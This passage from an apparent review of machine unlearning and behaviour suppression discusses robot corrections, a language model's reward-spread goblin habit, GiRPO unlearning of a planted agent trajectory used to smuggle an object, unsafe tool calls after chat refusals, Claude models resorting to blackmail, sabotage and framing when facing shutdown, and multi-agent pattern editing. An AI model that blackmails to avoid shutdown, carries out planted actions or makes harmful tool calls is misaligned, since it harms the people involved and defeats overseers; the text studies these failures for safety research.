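If nearly all later data must be deleted, an operator could restart from the original demonstrations without the forget set and let the robots collect new runs. This would repeat the clean network's history a few rounds late, much as Nguyen and Arora's algorithm starts again from an affected user. If the environment had not changed in the meantime, restarting would remove the deleted influence without a ledger or a suppression step. None of the compared methods does this. The network would perform worse until it caught up, and MUTE might still be preferable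 where that is unacceptable. On a small physical testbed, MUTE processed requests in 116 to 201 seconds, while retraining took 245 to 557.

### Corrections that contain the robot's own action

Even data that people supply later can carry the influence of deleted data. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, three users take turns correcting a simulated robot, which retrains after each turn. The users are computer programs, so the researchers could rerun the whole deployment without one of them to get a robot never influenced by that user.

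Some users take over and drive the robot themselves. Others only nudge it, and the log then records

(1 − α) × the robot's action + α × the user's preferred action.

Suppose a user who later leaves has taught the robot to steer at −1, a second user wants +1, and α is 0.3. The log records the second user's correction as 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 1 = −0.4. If the robot had never met the first user and steered at 0, the log would have recorded the same correction as +0.3. The retained correction therefore trains the robot to steer in the direction the deleted user wanted, even though the second user wanted the opposite.

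With takeovers, replaying the remaining sessions in their original order brought the robot as close to the clean one as two clean robots trained with different random seeds are to each other. With nudges at α = 0.3, the distance was 1.5 times that, and no other method reached the clean robot either. Replacing each logged correction with one based on the user's true preference, which no real operator would know, removed up to 64% of the excess of the deleted user's habits but hardly changed the distance to the clean robot. The deleted user had also affected which situations the other users saw and corrected, so the log had no corrections for situations that never arose.

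Retraining on all the remaining corrections at once failed even with takeovers, mainly because mixing the sessions lost the order of training, in which the latest corrections count most. Descent was not the main cause. On the simpler of the two tasks, the error was just as large when every user corrected the robot's original policy instead of its current one, so that nobody's corrections could depend on anyone else's. Losing the order of training may also have affected Ding and colleagues' retrained networks. Their test with the clean network's runs makes it an unlikely explanation for task requests, but they report no such test for the other two kinds.

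New data can also weaken a habit. When one user left and all the others opposed that user's preferred route, two more rounds of corrections reduced the excess use of the route from 66 percentage points to 18. The excess then levelled off at about 10 points because the robot was still training on the departed user's stored corrections, and deleting them reduced it to 1 point. The success check in the LIBERO experiments does not weaken habits in this way, because it rejects only runs that fail.

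### A habit that spread through reused outputs

The same loop also occurred in a deployed language model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The main source was an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

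During reinforcement learning, the reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy prompt, where it grew during training by nearly the same proportion as it did with the prompt. It seems to have spread because the two kinds of answer are similar and the same parameters produce both.

Reused outputs gave the behaviour a second way to spread. OpenAI trains its models partly on text that earlier models generated, and it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI did not report training a version without the reused text, so its account does not establish how much of the increase came from the reused text.

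The company retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Filtering was easier here than in the robot network because the habit shows up as specific words in the text. Even so, the investigators had to add raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, and they found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 had begun training before they found the cause, so they added an instruction discouraging the habit to Codex, the company's coding tool. This suppresses the behaviour without changing the model, and the company published a command that starts Codex without the instruction.

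## Stopping language-model agents from repeating an action sequence

An agent's unwanted behaviour may consist of actions that are each harmless on their own. In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026), Shi and Wang therefore treat a whole action sequence as the thing to forget. Their agents run on large language models (LLMs), which read a description of the agent's surroundings and write the next action as text. After unlearning, the agent should no longer produce the named sequence but should still complete the task in some other way. This goal is behaviour suppression, although Shi and Wang describe the result as removal.

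### Why a single action is too small a unit

In Shi and Wang's example, a household agent has to put an alarm clock on a desk. An attacker has planted a training run that also switches on a microwave, as a cover for smuggling out a hidden object. The run completes the task, so it earns a full reward and the agent learns from it. The agent may then switch on the microwave needlessly in other tasks when its situation is similar to the one in the planted run, such as when it has just picked up an egg and walked to a desk.

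Training the agent never to use a microwave would stop the repetition, but the agent could no longer heat food. Making it forget how to put alarm clocks on desks would also remove a useful skill. Shi and Wang conclude that the action sequence is the smallest unit worth forgetting.

### Putting the unwanted run in the group

Their method builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a language model on mathematics problems. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares the reward of each attempt with the rest of the group:

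advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes the actions in runs with a positive advantage more likely and those in runs with a negative advantage less likely. PPO usually needs a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO saves memory by using the group's average reward instead. If every run in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that group.

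GRPO cannot discourage the planted run, which completes the task and therefore scores well. Group-injected relative policy optimization (GiRPO), Shi and Wang's method, gives that run a bad score regardless. The agent first attempts the task several times, and GiRPO discards any attempt that exactly repeats the forget trajectory. It then adds the recorded forget trajectory to the group, as if the agent had just produced it, with a reward of

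lowest reward among the real runs − δ,

where δ is a small positive number. The forget trajectory is then always the worst run in the group, even if all the real ones failed.

Suppose four real runs each earn 10 and δ is 0.1, so the forget trajectory gets 9.9. If GRPO included all five in its statistics, the average would be 9.98 and the standard deviation 0.04. Each real run would have an advantage of (10 − 9.98)/0.04 = +0.5, and the forget trajectory would have (9.9 − 9.98)/0.04 = −2.0. The agent would learn to favour all four real runs, although none was better than the others. A smaller δ would not change these advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to δ. With G equally good real runs, the advantages are always 1/√G for each real run and −√G for the forget trajectory.

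GiRPO avoids this by calculating the average and standard deviation from the real runs alone. The real runs then have advantages of 0, as they would without unlearning. The forget trajectory is 0.1 below the average, but the standard deviation is zero, so dividing by it (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) gives a very large negative number. GiRPO therefore stops the advantage from falling below −λ. With λ = 0.1, the forget trajectory gets −0.1. This matches the gap in reward only because δ and λ are both 0.1 in this example. A further term in the training objective keeps the agent close to its original behaviour on all other tasks.

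In practice, the cap almost always sets the strength of the push. When Shi and Wang set both δ and λ to 1, the average advantage of the forget trajectories was −0.995. The push also has no built-in stopping point, because GiRPO puts the forget trajectory back into every group, however unlikely it has become, whereas under ordinary GRPO a trajectory that the agent has stopped producing drops out of training. GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can move an action's probability slows the push but doesn't end it. The operator therefore has to decide when to stop, as with TrajDeleter's forgetting phase.

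GiRPO and gradient ascent initially push the model in much the same direction, although Shi and Wang say that GiRPO suppresses the sequence as a whole while older methods such as gradient ascent break it into separate steps. GiRPO applies the same negative advantage to every action in the run, and lowers the probability of each action given everything before it. Shi and Wang's version of gradient ascent also shows the model the full history before each action. GiRPO differs mainly in limiting the push and letting the agent keep practising the task, so it can learn from other runs that succeed.

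### Results in a simulated household and shop

The first tests used ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator with 3,553 tasks, and an agent with 3 billion parameters. In one test, Shi and Wang chose a forget trajectory for each of the 650 "Clean" tasks, such as putting a clean apple on a side table.

Forgetting was measured in two ways. Exact match is the share of new runs whose actions are identical to the forget trajectory from start to finish. Judged similarity is a score from the language model GPT-4o-mini for how closely a new run's strategy resembles that of the forget trajectory. Even the original agent has an exact match of only 33.9%, because chance affects its choices.

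The preference-based baselines were direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the agent to prefer a substitute run to the one being forgotten, and negative preference optimization (NPO), which only lowers the probability of the run being forgotten.

| Agent | Success on Clean tasks | Exact match | Judged similarity | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 33.9% | 83.0% | 87.3% |
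| Gradient ascent | 0.9% | 0.2% | 13.4% | 76.6% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 19.9% | 75.1% | 82.0% |
| NPO | 1.2% | 0.5% | 13.6% | 85.6% |
| NPO, with GRPO on the other tasks | 82.5% | 12.2% | 67.4% | 89.0% |
| GiRPO | 88.4% | 1.4% | 60.5% | 88.5% |

Gradient ascent and NPO almost eliminated the sequences to be forgotten, but only because the agents could no longer do the tasks. GiRPO lowered exact match by 32.5 percentage points and the success rate by 3.1. It did similarly well on heating and cooling tasks. When the researchers instead picked 100 tasks at random from all types, exact match fell from 19.0% to 6.7% and the success rate rose from 82.0% to 87.0%, but judged similarity fell by only 5 points.

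The second set of tests used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and an agent with 7 billion parameters. The agent had to forget its action sequences for 100 of 1,000 shopping tasks. On those 100 tasks, GiRPO lowered exact match from 19.4% to 3.9%, while success rose from 68.1% to 76.2%. Gradient ascent lowered exact match to 6.2%, but success fell to 54.5%. Success probably rose under GiRPO because the extra reinforcement learning gave the agent more practice at the same tasks.

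The other methods in the table did not include such practice. The combination of NPO and GRPO, for example, applied GRPO only to the other tasks. When Shi and Wang added alternative runs of the Clean tasks to NPO's training, its success on them rose from 1.2% to 87.9%, almost the same as GiRPO's. NPO still forgot less than GiRPO, with an exact match of 12.0%, and its success on the cooling tasks dropped by 20 points. GiRPO therefore seems to be the better method, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

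Shi and Wang also tested a method from *Secure Forgetting* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that adds an instruction to the prompt and leaves the parameters unchanged. The method was designed for broad rules, such as exploring distant objects before nearby ones, and Shi and Wang wrote their own version because no code was public. With one forbidden sequence in the prompt, exact match on the Clean tasks fell only from 33.9% to 29.4%. Telling the agent to ignore the system prompt raised it to 31.2%.

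With 50 forbidden sequences in the prompt, exact match over all task types fell from 22.8% to 9.2%, and success fell from 88.1% to 76.6%. These figures show more forgetting and a less capable agent, although Shi and Wang say that forgetting deteriorates dramatically in this setting. A larger model might follow such instructions better than one with 3 billion parameters.

### Tasks where the forgotten run had worked

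Of the 650 forget trajectories, 595 had completed their task. Success on those tasks fell from 100% to 92.94% after GiRPO, which Shi and Wang attribute to the forgotten run being the only successful path the agent had learned for them. On the other 55 tasks, where the recorded run had failed, success rose from 0% to 40%. The agent lost about 42 tasks and gained 22, which accounts for the overall drop of 3 points.

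The starting values are 100% and 0% because the researchers divided the tasks by whether the recorded run had succeeded. If the original agent had tried all 650 again, it would probably have failed some of the 595 and completed some of the 55. Part of both changes may therefore be due to chance, and rerunning the original agent on each group would show how much.

The explanation also fits poorly with the other results. The original agent repeated the recorded sequence in 33.9% of its runs but succeeded in 91.5%, so more than half of its runs must have succeeded without it. The forgotten sequence may have been the only way to complete some tasks, but it cannot have been the only way to complete most of them.

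### What an exact match misses

The paper prints two runs of the alarm-clock task, neither of which includes the planted microwave. In the forgotten run, the agent goes to the dresser, takes the clock, goes to the desk and puts the clock down. After unlearning, the agent first goes to a drawer, opens it and finds nothing. It then performs the same four actions in the same order. (One heading labels the two runs the other way round, but the shorter one matches the paper's sample of forget data.)

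Under exact match, the agent counts as having completely forgotten the sequence, although it still carries out every step and has only added a detour. For an ordinary errand, the detour makes the agent slightly slower. In the poisoned version, an agent that looked into an empty drawer and then ran the microwave as before would also count as having forgotten. The request is to forget one sequence, so it doesn't cover a pattern that many sequences share, such as needless use of the microwave.

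GiRPO's training has the same gap. It discards a real run only if the run copies the forget trajectory exactly. A near copy that still runs the microwave completes the task and earns the full reward, so training treats it the same as a clean run. If the other runs in the group fail, training reinforces the near copy. The forget trajectories in the experiments appear to be ordinary runs, so the results do not show whether GiRPO would remove a planted action. A direct test would plant one and count how often the agent uses the microwave in tasks that don't call for it, including the egg task.

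Judged similarity should catch near copies, and it fell from 83.0% to 60.5% on the Clean tasks. This drop is hard to interpret because any two sensible ways of cleaning an apple share several steps, and Shi and Wang do not report how the judge scores two successful runs that take different routes.

### Whether the sequence has left the model

Shi and Wang contrast their method, trajectory unlearning, with guardrails, which are separate programs that block an agent's unsafe actions. A guardrail leaves the behaviour in the model's parameters, so the behaviour can return when somebody switches the guardrail off. They write that trajectory unlearning "removes the undesired action sequence from the model itself" and is therefore more durable.

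GiRPO does change the parameters, so there is no filter or instruction to switch off. But all the tests measure the agent's behaviour, which can support a claim of suppression but not of removal. The paper includes no retrained reference and no relearning test. Shi and Wang leave membership tests for trajectories and tests of recovery through fine-tuning or prompting to future work. They call these natural extensions, not limitations, yet their claim about durability depends on the results. They tested the instruction to ignore the system prompt only against the prompt-based method.

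It is also unclear what a retrained reference would be here. The 595 successful forget trajectories are 91.5% of the total, the same as the original agent's success rate on these tasks, which suggests that the researchers recorded them by running the finished agent. If so, the trajectories were never training data, and an agent trained without them is the original agent, whose exact match is 33.9%. There would be no influence to remove, and lowering the exact match to 1.4% would only be suppression.

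Relearning tests on language models suggest that unlearning may not last. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes one such test using TOFU's invented authors. Models that had unlearned facts through gradient ascent or NPO regained them rapidly when trained on those facts again, while a retrained model learned them more slowly. Deeb and Roger's test, which trains a model on half of the forgotten material and checks whether it recovers the rest, would also suit GiRPO.

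Ordinary further training could also bring a forgotten sequence back. The low reward applies only within GiRPO, so once the operator stops adding the forget trajectory to the group, a run that repeats it earns the full reward again. That reward would not favour the old sequence over an equally good alternative, but if the agent now fails more often, the old sequence has an advantage, and reinforcement learning would strengthen it as soon as the agent happened to repeat it.

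An agent may also keep the sequence outside its parameters. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent can recover forgotten information from its stored memory or by searching for it with a tool. An agent that saves notes on its successful runs could similarly look up the old sequence and follow it. The paper's benchmark, AUBench, covers facts rather than actions, but it includes the kind of control that Shi and Wang lack, a complete agent built only from retained data. The reported experiments do not show how often agents recover forgotten facts, because neither the memory nor the searchable documents contained them.

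### From refusing in chat to acting with tools

Shi and Wang assume that suppressing what a model says doesn't necessarily change what it does, and there is good evidence for this. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five language models harmful requests from finance, healthcare, education and law. They presented each request once as plain chat and also in versions where the model could use tools, for example to place a trade or change a student's grade. They used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool use.

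Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the ordinary tool version. Command R had the lowest rate, but it used a tool for only 11% of all harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The tool versions mentioned the tools explicitly, so the change of wording may explain part of the gap between chat and tool use. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found the same kind of gap in six frontier models, even when the system prompt stressed safety.

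Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring this pattern to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls. However, the models mostly stopped using the tool instead of making a safer call, so this too replaced one behaviour with another and made the models less useful.

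Safety training can have the same limit. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in invented workplace scenarios. In one, an agent learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair in the company's email. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time.

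Nearly all of these models' safety training consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, but concluded that the safety training had mostly failed to extend to it. When they ran a small version of the safety training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly and soon levelled off.

The researchers then tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, which took the harmful action in an average of 22% of runs across three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime). Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model had behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. When the training examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

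A very different dataset worked equally well with 1/28 as much text. It contained only conversations in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The model never uses a tool in these conversations and never faces the temptation itself. Chat training can therefore change what an agent does, and the earlier training seems to have failed because of both its content and its format. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its written principles.

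Format made some difference. When Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to their ordinary safety conversations, harmful actions in the test scenarios declined faster during training, by a small but significant margin, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

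When a model is trained on scenarios like those in the test, a low rate of misbehaviour in them is weak evidence of how it will behave in other scenarios, even similar ones. This drawback also applies to GiRPO. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have it. The researchers add that their tests cannot rule out harmful actions in scenarios they did not think of.

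Some neighbouring cases are predictable, because suppressed behaviour tends to persist in situations that resemble the original training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, which almost eliminated harmful answers to the standard test questions. When a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string, as if they were code, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41%. GPT-4o without the insecure-code training gave no such answers.

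## Removing a habit of cooperation from a team of agents

A habit of cooperation can belong to a whole team instead of one agent. For example, five robots may learn to get through a doorway by having one wait while another goes through, and any robot can take either role. In *When Cooperation Must Change*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study how to make a trained team give up such a habit and still do its job. They call this unlearning, but their stated goal is only to change behaviour, and they do not claim to remove every trace of the old strategy from the parameters.

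A practical example is a group of web caches, servers that keep copies of content close to its users. One cache may learn not to store a file because its neighbour has it. If new rules forbid the two from sharing that file, blocking the transfer is not enough, because the first cache would still not store the file and would have to fetch it from the distant original server every time.

The agents learn by multi-agent reinforcement learning. They share one reward, but each chooses its actions from its own observations. Several agents may run copies of the same network.

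### Writing the pattern as a formula

Wu and colleagues specify the pattern in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events:

φ = ◇[∃ i ≠ j: Block(i, door) ∧ ◇≤k Pass(j, door)].

Here ◇ means "at some point", ◇≤k means "within k steps", and ∃ i ≠ j means "there are two different agents". The formula is true of a run if some agent blocks the door and a different one passes within k steps.

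A small automaton, which has a few states and reads events as they happen, checks each run. Suppose k is 3 and agent 2 blocks the door at step 10. The automaton then moves from its waiting state to an alert state. If agent 5 passes at step 12, the automaton moves to an accepting state and the run counts as an instance of the pattern. If no other agent has passed by step 13, it returns to waiting. CARVE, the researchers' method, adds the automaton's state to the description of the environment, so a network can judge from a single time step how far the pattern has progressed. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) used a similar construction for the opposite purpose, to teach a team to satisfy a formula.

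Deleting trajectories is a poor way to remove such a pattern. Five agents can fill the two roles in 20 ways, so deleting every run in which agent 2 blocks for agent 5 leaves runs with the other 19 arrangements. If the agents share a network, training on those runs also reinforces the pattern in agents 2 and 5. In the experiments, TrajDeleter lowered the average worst-case rate of the pattern only from 0.87 to 0.75. However, three of the five benchmarks had only two agents, so other pairs can't explain why the pattern persisted there. Other runs by the same pair are a more likely explanation.

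Two measures track the pattern. The nominal rate is the share of ordinary runs in which it occurs. The worst-case elicitation rate is the highest share in any context from a set V chosen to bring it out, such as unfamiliar partners, new starting positions or swapped roles:

WER = max over v in V of P(a run in context v satisfies φ).

A successful edit has a low worst-case rate and loses no more than a set amount of return. The standard involves no retrained reference.

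### How CARVE edits the team

CARVE first identifies which agents make the pattern more likely, and when. The network Q^J estimates the team's expected remaining return, and the network Q^φ estimates the probability that the automaton will eventually accept. CARVE replaces some agents' actions with others that the original policy could plausibly have taken and measures how Q^φ changes.

Suppose Q^φ is 0.9 when agent 2 blocks and agent 5 heads for the door, 0.2 when only one of these happens, and 0.1 when neither does. Agent 2's blocking adds 0.1 if agent 5 does something else and 0.7 if agent 5 heads for the door. The average of the two, 0.4, is agent 2's Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among contributors. Agent 5's is also 0.4. A separate score for the pair, 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6, measures the risk they create only by acting together. Decisions with high scores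 get more weight in the later stages.

CARVE then chooses directions in which to change the parameters. Let G measure how strongly a change affects the high-weight decisions, and F how strongly it affects decisions in runs without the pattern. CARVE looks for directions u with a high ratio

uᵀGu / uᵀ(F + λ₀I)u,

where λ₀ is a small constant that keeps the ratio stable. A direction that scores 4 on the pattern and 2 on retained skills has a ratio of about 2. One that scores 1 and 0.1 has a ratio of about 10, so CARVE prefers it. By default it keeps eight directions and changes about 12% of the policy's parameters. The ratio is the same for u and −u, so it cannot show whether a change would weaken the pattern or strengthen it.

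The third stage settles that by teaching the team what to do instead. A teacher that can see the whole team gives each joint action a a probability proportional to

π₀(a) exp(βQ^J(a) − λQ^φ(a)),

where π₀ is the original policy, β is 1 and λ is 8. Suppose the original team chooses the pattern 90% of the time, with an expected return of 10 and a Q^φ of 0.9. It chooses an alternative the other 10% of the time, with an expected return of 9.5 and a Q^φ of 0.1. The teacher then chooses the alternative about 98% of the time.

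Each agent learns to imitate its own part of the teacher's behaviour, while a penalty keeps it close to its old behaviour in runs without the pattern. Learning the parts separately can spoil the coordination. If the teacher sends agent 2 before agent 5 half the time and agent 5 before agent 2 the other half, agents that copy their parts independently will both go or both wait half the time.

Finally, CARVE audits the edited team in contexts meant to bring the pattern back. If the pattern still occurs too often, CARVE adds the runs that show it to the training data and continues training. It accepts the edit once both rates have fallen by a set amount and the team still earns enough reward. This test is weaker than the stated goal, which limits how often the pattern may still occur. The finished team runs without the automaton.

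### A filter outside the network

The alternative to editing the network is a runtime filter, or shield, that replaces forbidden actions before the agents carry them out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) stresses that a shield does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm, which makes it easy to add to a trained agent.

Wu and colleagues compared a filter with CARVE on Passage, a multi-robot task from *VMAS* (Bettini, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2022). Five robots have to get through a gap in a barrier and return to formation on the other side, with penalties for collisions. The forbidden pattern is one robot waiting near the gap while another takes priority.

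| Team | Worst-case rate | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.755 | 47.5 |
| With the filter | 0.341 | 29.6 |
| After CARVE | 0.340 | 158.2 |

The filter and CARVE suppressed the pattern equally well, but the filtered team did much worse at the task. Its network had not changed, so it continued to output the old actions, the filter blocked them, and the robots made little progress near the gap. Switching off the filter would restore the original behaviour, whereas CARVE builds the suppression into the parameters.

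*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) shows that a network may learn little from a filter that corrects its actions during training. The researchers trained simulated robots with a filter that corrected unsafe moves. With one standard learning algorithm, the robots collided in 98.3% of episodes after the filter was removed, because it had hidden the consequences of the unsafe moves they proposed. The researchers then also trained the network to imitate the filter's corrections, including in invented near-collisions. With this method, robots that sensed only their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter.

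CARVE suppresses behaviour by changing the parameters, but this is still not removal. Yoon and colleagues class filters as external controls because filters leave the weights unchanged, but CARVE does not meet their definition of unlearning either, since it has no forget set.

It is also odd that the pattern survived the filter, since a filter that caught every action that completes the pattern would bring the rate to zero. One possible reason is that actions in VMAS are forces, so momentum may carry a robot through the gap after the filter has changed its action.

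### Why the return more than tripled

Forbidding a strategy cannot raise the best return a team could achieve, so the rise from 47.5 to 158.2 means that the original team was far from its best and that it also learned to do the task better during the edit. The original team had trained on about 3 million frames, whereas Bettini and colleagues used 24 million interactions in their benchmark runs on other VMAS tasks.

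Other methods that continued training also raised the return on Passage, to between 103 and 144. These included ordinary fine-tuning against the pattern and adding a penalty for it to the reward. CARVE's teacher also favours return directly. Q^φ never exceeds 1, so with λ = 8 a joint action expected to earn 8 more points can outweigh the certainty of completing the pattern.

The ablations, which leave out one part of CARVE at a time, support the same conclusion. The table gives averages over Passage and two other VMAS tasks, Give Way and Flocking. Passage has by far the largest returns, so it has the most effect on the averages in the last column. The original teams averaged 17.2 in that column. Utility is the share of the original return that a team keeps, capped at 1.

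| Version | Fall in worst-case rate | Utility | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CARVE | 0.392 | 0.999 | 54.2 |
| Random weights instead of attribution | 0.162 | 0.963 | 51.7 |
| Parameters chosen without regard to retained skills | 0.308 | 0.904 | 33.3 |
| No penalty for changing retained behaviour | 0.390 | 0.645 | 32.8 |
| No teacher | 0.274 | 0.987 | 33.5 |
| All parameters free to change | 0.340 | 0.737 | −103.6 |

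Attribution matters most for suppressing the pattern, and the version with random weights still kept nearly all of the rise in return. After 200 update steps, the worst-case rate had fallen by 0.399, but the average return was only 36.1. Another 600 steps raised the return to 54.2 without suppressing the pattern any further. Most of the rise therefore seems to come from extra learning, not from giving up the pattern. The utility score doesn't show this because it is capped, so a team that triples its return scores the same as one that keeps it unchanged.

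The filtered team had no such extra training. A fairer test would train it for equally long with the filter in place. Oh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the return an agent eventually reaches, provided the agent both trains and operates with it. The proof covers a single agent, but Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Oh but not the researchers behind CARVE, extended the idea to two competing players in *Turning Safety into Competence*. In their simulated touchdown game, four-legged robots that had trained with a filter won more often than robots trained with eight other safety methods.

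Passage is also an especially hard test for a filter added to a finished team. *FASTFUNNELS* (2026) explains that many multi-robot systems slow down in narrow spaces because their attempts to stay safe end in deadlock. The comparison shows that adding such a filter can damage the team, but not that it necessarily does.

CARVE's lead on Passage is smaller against the methods that did keep training. Its worst-case rate was 0.340, compared with 0.365 to 0.512 for the others. The returns are too noisy to rank the methods closely. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the edited team earned 158.2 and its teacher 121.1, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −8 to 231.

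### Results on five benchmarks

| Benchmark | Pattern to forget | Nominal rate | Worst-case rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMACv2, StarCraft battles | Units attack the same enemy together | 0.469 → 0.144 | 0.875 → 0.500 | 0.941 |
| Overcooked, a shared kitchen | One player cooks and the other delivers | 1.000 → 0 | 1.000 → 0 | 0.542 |
| VMAS Flocking | One robot leads the flock | 0.357 → 0.157 | 0.793 → 0.222 | 1.000 |
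| RWARE, a warehouse | One robot carries and the other yields | 0.875 → 0 | 0.875 → 0 | 1.000 |
| LBF, collecting food | A fixed pair collects food together | 0.792 → 0 | 0.792 → 0 | 0.938 |

On average, CARVE reduced the nominal rate by 91.4% and the worst-case rate by 83.3%. The median loss of utility was 5.9%, but the mean was 11.6% because the Overcooked team lost almost half its return. This was probably because cooking and delivering were hard to organise any other way.

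The strongest evidence for CARVE comes from the kitchen, the warehouse and the food task. It was the only method that eliminated the pattern in all three and left a working team. The filter and four other methods also eliminated the pattern in all three, but their teams earned nothing. CARVE took less than 1% of the original training time in every benchmark. The edited teams chose actions as quickly as before, whereas the filter added 19% to 31% to the time per decision.

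Give Way, which is not in the table, shows how much the result depends on the wording of the request. Two robots face each other in a corridor, and according to Bettini and colleagues, one has to give way to solve the task. The request was to forget giving way. CARVE lowered the rate of the pattern from 0.502 to 0.313, while the return barely changed, from 3.71 to 3.68. If giving way is the only solution, some of the edited robots may still be giving way in a form that the automaton does not count. The request describes the yielding robot as nearly still, so one that kept moving a little while it waited might not be counted. Similarly, an agent can escape an exact-match test by adding a detour to a forgotten action sequence.

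### Whether a search can show absence

Finding the pattern in one context proves that the team can still produce it, but not finding it is much weaker evidence that the team can't, because the worst-case rate covers only the contexts tested. In Flocking, the edited team's rate was 0.222 in the standard audit, but it rose to 0.290 when the researchers swapped the robots' identities and to 0.280 with new random starting conditions.

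The zeros may also be based on few episodes. Every rate reported for the warehouse is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that the researchers ran as few as eight episodes per context. A team that still used the pattern in 30% of episodes would have about a 6% chance of never using it in eight.

When the behaviour is rare, it takes many more runs to learn much about how often it occurs. Showing that a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε random episodes (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*). One of their agents, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To find failures sooner, they trained a network on falls from earlier, weaker versions of the agent and used it to pick risky starting positions. For a typical agent, this search took about 33 episodes to find a failure. CARVE could use a similar search, since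 Q^φ already estimates where the pattern is likely. But such a search can miss kinds of failure that the weaker versions never showed.

Searching for situations in which a team fails can expose weaknesses even after long training. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) optimised game situations to make a football team perform badly, and found tactical errors in a system that had trained for 45 days. CARVE's extra tests, which swapped identities and used three new random seeds, were milder. Changing the size of a team can also expose failures. One version of the robots that Gadipudi and colleagues trained had no collisions in its training setting of three robots, but collided in 7% of episodes with sixteen.

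A proof could cover untested contexts, but only under assumptions. Gadipudi and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability of a collision for robots with simple dynamics, provided that the network's training situations cover those it will meet. CARVE has no comparable guarantee for the forbidden pattern. Its theorem about choosing parameters does not show that the pattern becomes rarer, and its bound on lost return depends on conditions that the experiments did not check.

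Even a pattern that is truly absent after the edit may return with further training. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen when the old strategy is still the best one under the original reward, but they treat preventing it as a separate problem. An operator who keeps training the team would also have to change the reward, or repeat the audit after each round.
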